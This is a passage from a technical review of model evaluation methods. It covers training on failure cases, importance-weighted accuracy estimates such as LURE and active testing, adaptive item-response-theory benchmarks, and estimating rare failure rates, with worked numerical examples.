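where n is how many times the search has already built on that question, N is the same count for the question one level above, and β sets how much the search explores. Suppose N is 10 and β is 1. A question that led to six failures in eight attempts scores 1.29, and one that led to no failures in its only attempt scores 1.52. The search picks the second, because one attempt is too few to rule it out.

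When the search started from MMLU questions, the error rate was 47% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 86% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Huang and colleagues then group the failures by kind of mistake and compare them with similar questions the model got right, to find where each weakness ends. Developers could use these groups to choose topics for new training items, as Liang and colleagues did with mathematics problems.

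*Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes a system that retrains small language models after they fail in use. Each time, it starts from the base model instead of the last fine-tuned version, so developers can trace a new failure to a gap or an error in the current dataset and undo a bad update by going back to the previous dataset.

Data made from failures can also be repetitive. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) warns that a language model asked to create new items from a single failure often just changes the wording. Its system instead looks for the mistake that several failures have in common. In one example, an AI agent treated the first page of search results as the complete list, and the system could then create varied tasks to test for this mistake.

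Mixing in ordinary data is still common, as it was with ANLI. The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a document-reading model whose developers generate new examples from its errors and mix them with the original training data at a fixed ratio. They then test the model on hard documents kept out of training and check whether it has become worse at anything else.

### Whether the dataset will outlive the model

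Lowell and colleagues point out that datasets often outlast the models that shaped them, because labels are expensive and models improve quickly. That matters less if an automatic checker can mark the answers. *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025) built a separate set of failures for every model by asking for up to 64 answers to each question. Developers can repeat this process for each new model. Questions written by paid experts are much harder to replace, so whether they also help later models matters more.

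Evidence about reuse in current models is mostly indirect. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) used training sets selected with a 1.5-billion-parameter model to train a 7-billion-parameter one, and the sets ranked similarly for both (rank correlation 0.82). The two models came from the same family, which probably made reuse easier. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that the choice of training data generally affects small and large models similarly, even with a 175-fold difference in computation, though this sometimes fails when the small model is much smaller. These findings are about data that is good for both models, which is not the same as data that one of them got wrong.

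A direct test would repeat Lowell and colleagues' design with current models. Researchers would start with one large pool of expert questions and two models from different developers, one old and one new. They would make three training sets from the pool at equal cost, one of questions the old model got wrong, one of questions the new model got wrong and one of random questions, and check every answer. They would then train copies of the new model on each set, mixed with the same ordinary data, and test them on fresh random questions and on fresh failures of both models.

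If training on the old model's failures gave better results on the random questions than training on the random set, experts' work on those failures would probably remain useful for later models. If only the new model's own failures gave better results, developers should budget for new questions with each model. If the random set gave the best results, developers would do better to collect questions without selecting for any model's failures, unless they particularly cared about the kinds of question that models fail.

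## Estimating a model's accuracy from items chosen for difficulty

A test full of hard items makes a model look worse than it is. Importance weighting corrects for this when each item's chance of selection is known. It multiplies each result by the inverse of that chance to estimate the score the model would get on the whole pool.

Suppose a model has an error rate of 5% on the 900 common items in a pool and 50% on the 100 rare ones. It gets 45 common and 50 rare items wrong, so its true error rate is 95/1,000, or 9.5%. To learn more about the rare items, an experimenter draws 50 of each kind. On average, the model gets 2.5 of the common ones and 25 of the rare ones wrong, a raw error rate of 27.5%.

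Each common item had a 50/900 chance of selection, so each one drawn stands for 18 items. Each rare item had a 50/100 chance, so it stands for 2. The weighted error rate is

(2.5 × 18 + 25 × 2) / 1,000 = 9.5%,

which is the true figure. The experimenter sees five times as many rare items as a random sample of 100 would contain, and loses no precision. The standard error is about 2.9 percentage points either way.

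### Sampling in proportion to the loss

Some ways of choosing items give more precise estimates than others. Let ℓᵢ be the loss on item i, N the number of items and R the average loss, which is what we want to know. Draw one item, giving item i a probability of qᵢ, and use ℓᵢ/(Nqᵢ) as the estimate. Its average over all possible draws is

Σ qᵢ × ℓᵢ/(Nqᵢ) = (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ = R,

so the estimate is right on average whatever the probabilities are, as long as every item has some chance. The probabilities do affect the variance, which is

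(1/N²) Σ ℓᵢ²/qᵢ − R².

If each probability is proportional to the loss, so that qᵢ = ℓᵢ/(NR), then ℓᵢ/(Nqᵢ) equals R for every item. Any single draw therefore gives the exact answer, and the variance is zero, the lowest possible. A large loss on the chosen item doesn't inflate the estimate, because it is divided by a proportionally large selection probability.

The losses aren't known before the test, so Kossen and colleagues sample items in proportion to their expected loss. When chance affects the answers, the best probabilities are instead proportional to the square root of the expected squared loss, because they minimise the sum of the expected squared losses, each divided by the item's sampling probability qᵢ. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) recommend this root-mean-square rule in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*.

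The difference matters in the example above. If the experimenter knows the two error rates but not which items the model will get wrong, 100 draws (allowing repeats) give these results:

| Sampling rule | Rare items drawn, on average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 10 | 2.9 points |
| In proportion to expected loss | 53 | 2.9 points |
| In proportion to root-mean-square loss | 26 | 2.5 points |

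With right-or-wrong scoring, sampling in proportion to the expected loss is exactly as precise as sampling at random. The root-mean-square rule, which favours the rare items less strongly, needs about a quarter fewer answers for the same precision. The saving would be much larger if the experimenter could predict which individual items the model will fail. Seeking out likely errors is therefore a good way to measure a model if the experimenter selects items randomly and weights the results, but how much it helps depends on how predictable the errors are.

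### Why every item needs a chance

The method fails if it always selects the item with the highest predicted loss. That item is selected with probability 1, so it is weighted to represent only itself, and the other 999 items can never be selected. After one draw, the weighted estimate of the error rate can't exceed 1/1,000, or 0.1%, however badly the model does on the rest.

*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) shows that when a sampling rule completely ignores some items, the estimate falls short by the sum of those items' losses divided by N. If the experimenter samples only from the 100 rare items, the raw error rate is 50% and the weighted one is 5%, because the 45 errors on common items can never be sampled.

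A simple fix is to ignore the selection rule with a small probability, say 10%, and draw an item at random instead. No item then counts for more than ten times what it would in a random sample. Alternatively, the experimenter can turn the scores into probabilities, so that high-scoring items are more likely, but not certain, to enter the test.

### Drawing each item only once

The derivation above allowed the same item to be drawn twice, but there is no reason to pay for the same label again. Once the experimenter removes labelled items from the pool, the ordinary weights are no longer correct, because each later draw estimates only the losses of the remaining items. If the hardest items are drawn first, the estimated loss will be too low.

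Farquhar and colleagues first add back the losses already observed, which makes each draw a fair estimate of the whole pool's loss. But averaging these estimates gives items drawn early more influence than items drawn late, even when the selection is purely random. Their final version, the levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE), removes that quirk. It averages vₘ × ℓₘ over the M labelled items, where the weight of the mth item is

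vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1]

and qₘ is the chance that the item had when the experimenter drew it. Suppose the experimenter labels 100 out of 1,000 items. If the first item had twice the chance it would have had in a random draw, its weight is 0.55. If it had half that chance, its weight is 1.90. Under purely random selection every weight is 1, and the same is true if the experimenter labels the whole pool.

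### Why the same correction can hurt training

Actively chosen training items include too many unusual ones, so it seems natural to use the same weights in training. Farquhar and colleagues found that this helped for linear regression, because when a line fits the data poorly, its position depends on the mix of items.

For neural networks that classified small images, the weights made no difference or did slight harm. Farquhar and colleagues think this is because two biases cancelled out. A flexible network fits its training items better than new ones, so its training loss is too low. Active learning picks hard items, which pushes the training loss up. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) also explains that removing only the second bias can leave nothing to offset the first.

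Their measurements fit this account. In linear regression, the overfitting bias was small compared with the selection bias. In the network trained on handwritten digits, the two biases were similar in size but opposite in sign. Still, the account seems incomplete, because adding a constant to the training loss wouldn't change which model has the lowest loss. The extra emphasis on hard items must also lead the network to a better solution, and it's less clear why.

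None of this applies to testing, where the model is already fixed. Farquhar and colleagues say that correcting the bias during testing has little downside and usually helps.

### Active testing

Kossen and colleagues combined LURE with their surrogate models, which predict where the target model will go wrong. The combination needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling for the same precision on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10, and about half as many on CIFAR-100.

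The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on the surrogate. When Kossen and colleagues trained a network on only 250 pictures of clothes and used its own uncertainty to choose test items, the estimates were worse than with random sampling. The network was sometimes confidently wrong, so the items with the largest losses had little chance of selection. When one of them was selected, its large loss was given a large weight, and the estimate jumped. A random forest, a much simpler kind of model, was the best surrogate in that test because it made different mistakes. In another test, five small networks together were a better surrogate than one larger network.

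Retraining a surrogate after every label would take far too much computation for a large language model. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model with a few labelled examples in its prompt as the surrogate throughout. The surrogate can be much smaller than the target. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 worked well for testing the 70-billion-parameter version. The experimenter can also select items using only the surrogate's uncertainty, so that the target has to answer only the chosen items.

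Across four text-classification tasks, Berrada and colleagues found that the typical squared error of the estimate was 32% lower than with random sampling. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so this is like saving about a third of the labels. The method also beat random sampling in most tests on MMLU, where the surrogates were weaker. But the models are old and the tasks mostly easy, and the saving could be different for long written answers.

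Active testing clearly failed in one case, on a set of film reviews with the 70-billion-parameter model as both surrogate and target. Berrada and colleagues looked at the 45 reviews with the highest losses and found that 75% had wrong labels. A good surrogate predicts that the target will be right on such items, so they are unlikely to be selected, but when one is selected, its wrong label produces a huge loss. Removing the 136 reviews with the highest losses solved the problem. However, a third of them had correct labels, so this also removed about 45 of the model's worst real mistakes. In ordinary active testing, most of the labels needed to find these high-loss items don't exist yet.

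### When the predictor is poor

On CIFAR-100, where Kossen and colleagues had halved the number of labels, Ashouritaklimi and colleagues found that random sampling beat LURE. They attributed this to their surrogate tracking the losses poorly. The weights still make the estimate right on average, but someone who runs the test only once may still get an inaccurate estimate.

Their own method relies less on the surrogate. A second predictor that takes little compute guesses the label of every item in the pool, and the experimenter calculates what the target model's loss would be if those guesses were right. The real labels are then needed only to measure how far this figure is from the true loss. If the guessed labels imply an error rate of 12% and the weighted sample shows that this is 2.5 points too high, the estimate is 9.5%. In tests with 500 labels, this method beat both random sampling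 and LURE in almost every case, and its worst version roughly tied with random sampling on one image dataset.

It also gives confidence intervals that are proven valid for large samples. Berrada and colleagues had offered a simpler way to estimate the error from a single run, but without that guarantee. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 88% of the time.

*Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) proposes dropping the weights and using the surrogate to predict all the missing labels. This can work well with very few labels, but any mistake in the surrogate directly affects the estimated score. Berrada and colleagues found this method much less reliable than LURE when they used low-compute surrogates.

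### Tests that adapt to ability

School and university testing has a different solution, which doesn't seek errors at all. Item response theory assumes that each test-taker has an ability θ, and that each item has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which says how sharply the item separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. In the version that Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use, the probability of a correct answer is

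p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

The information that an answer gives about ability is

a² × p(1 − p).

For a given discrimination, an item's information is largest when its difficulty equals the test-taker's ability, which gives them a 50% chance of being right. If the discrimination, a, is 1, an item at the test-taker's level gives 0.25 units of information, while one that is 3 units too hard gives 0.045, because a wrong answer was almost certain. It would take more than five of the hard items to replace one well-matched item. An adaptive test therefore starts with an item of medium difficulty and then keeps picking the most informative one for its current estimate of ability.

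Two models can answer completely different questions and still get comparable scores, because the score is an estimate of ability rather than the percentage correct. The estimate already accounts for item difficulty, so it doesn't need selection weights.

Hofmann and colleagues fitted the item parameters to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks. They then tested six other models at 61 to 94 points each during training. To check the scores' validity, they used each model's score on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests the same skill. The table shows how many places off the predictions were on average.

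| Items per benchmark | Random items, percentage correct | Random items, ability score | Adaptive items, ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

Much of the improvement came from the scoring. With 500 items, choosing them adaptively added almost nothing, but adaptive choice made the scores far steadier from one point in training to the next. With 100 items, the measure of fluctuation was 19.8 for random items with ordinary scoring, 17.8 for random items with ability scores, and 6.1 for adaptive items. On MMLU, the adaptive test beat random selection on both counts with a fiftieth of the items.

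Adaptive testing also selected fewer mislabelled items, averaging 0.01 in a 100-item test, compared with 0.75 in a random test of the same length. Strong models do no better than weak ones on a mislabelled item, so its discrimination is low and an adaptive test rarely picks it. Choosing items because a model fails them favours mislabelled items instead. However, adaptive selection could also exclude a sound item that tests an unusual skill, because success on it may have little to do with general ability.

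Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, fitted item parameters using more than 3,000 models and stopped each test once its estimate was precise enough. On HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark with 5,600 items, 41 adaptive items gave a smaller error in estimated ability than 100 random items did (0.157 against 0.240). Converting the results back to percentage correct removes most of this advantage. The error was then 2.0 points for the 41 adaptive items and 2.4 for the 100 random ones, and on TruthfulQA, 48 adaptive items did slightly worse than 100 random ones. Adaptive testing still uses about half as many items as random selection, but this saving is much smaller than the comparison with all 5,600 items suggests.

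*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) extends adaptive testing to graded scores and uses most of its questions to separate models whose scores are close. With 2% of the full evaluation budget, its ranking had a correlation of 0.75 with the full ranking, so about 87% of pairs of models were in the right order, compared with about 81% for random sampling. With people, time can matter as much as the number of questions, and Gautheron and colleagues' software for human participants can also learn to avoid items that take too long.

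These estimates depend on the item parameters being right for the model being tested. If a question is easy for one family of models and hard for another of equal ability, the ability score will be unfair to one of them. Li and colleagues checked this by leaving out all 321 models of the Mixtral family when they fitted the parameters for a science benchmark. The average error in reconstructed accuracy rose from 3.2 points to 4.4, and it rose by the same amount for models released after the ones in the fit. A much stronger model causes a worse problem. Hofmann and colleagues note that the questions no earlier model could answer all get the same maximum difficulty, so their difficulties can't be compared until somebody refits the parameters with newer models.

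### Finding failures and measuring how common they are

Developers often want both a list of failures to fix and an estimate of how often failures happen. Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues, in *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, produce both for self-driving cars at Waymo. Their pool is 44,911 short stretches of recorded driving, which a simulator can replay with the car's software in control. They count a stretch as a failure if the car comes too close to a collision, and they set the threshold so that 1% of stretches fail.

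The system begins with a small random batch of stretches. It then simulates the stretches that should most reduce its uncertainty about where the failures are, using a simulation that needs less compute when that is good enough. From the results, it estimates every stretch's chance of failure. Finally, it draws about 2,250 stretches at random, strongly favouring likely failures, and weights the results to correct for this. If its estimates for individual stretches are wrong, the overall failure rate it calculates is less precise but still right on average.

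This final sample contained 51% of all the failures, ten times as many as a random sample of the same size. Sinha and colleagues also report that the variance of the estimated failure rate was 15 times lower than with random sampling. This seems to overstate the improvement, because the variance they give for their random baseline is about three times what the usual formula predicts for an ordinary random sample of 2,250. The baseline's variance is probably higher because it drew stretches with random, unequal probabilities. Compared with an ordinary random sample, the method's variance would be about five times lower, which is still a large gain.

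Measuring the failure rate of a language model that almost never fails requires a similar method. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a random sample of 100,000 questions contains one failure on average. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that such failures cluster among certain inputs, so its method learns to sample from those inputs and then weights the results. It also includes some ordinary sampling to keep the weights from growing too large.

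*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applies the weights to a model's answers instead of its questions. It samples answers from an amplified version of the model that fails more often, then weights each failure by the probability that the real model would write that answer, divided by the probability that the amplified version would. In one illustration, 1,024 attempts produced 124 failures. The weighted estimate can't account for failures that the amplified version rarely writes, and a few heavily weighted failures can dominate it. The paper therefore uses it only to check the main estimate, which is extrapolated from the amplified version's failure rate.

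### Items with no known chance of selection

Weights can only correct a sample to match a defined population. Waymo's estimate describes those 44,911 stretches of driving, and it will be wrong for a new city if the traffic there is different. For a chatbot, the population might be all the questions users will ask next year, and nobody has a list of those to sample from.

Accuracy is harder to estimate from items that people write to fool a model, because nobody knows the chance that a writer would come up with a particular question. Humanity's Last Exam has a log of writers' attempts to fool models, so it could in principle sample the rejected attempts and weight them. But the resulting estimate would cover only the questions those writers tried against those models, not expert questions in general.

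A test that comes from filtering a fixed pool is easier to repair, as long as the builder keeps some of the discarded items. In the earlier example, a test made of model A's 200 failures gave model B a score of 50% instead of 80%. Suppose the builder also keeps a random 40 of the 800 questions that A got right, of which B missed 100, and counts each one 20 times. B gets 100 of A's failures wrong and, on average, 5 of the 40, so its estimated error rate is

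(100 + 5 × 20) / 1,000 = 20%,

which is correct. The estimate is rather rough, with a standard error of about 4 points, because so few questions stand for most of the pool. A random sample of 240 questions, the same number in total, would have a standard error below 3 points. The builder could improve the estimate by keeping more of the questions that A got right.
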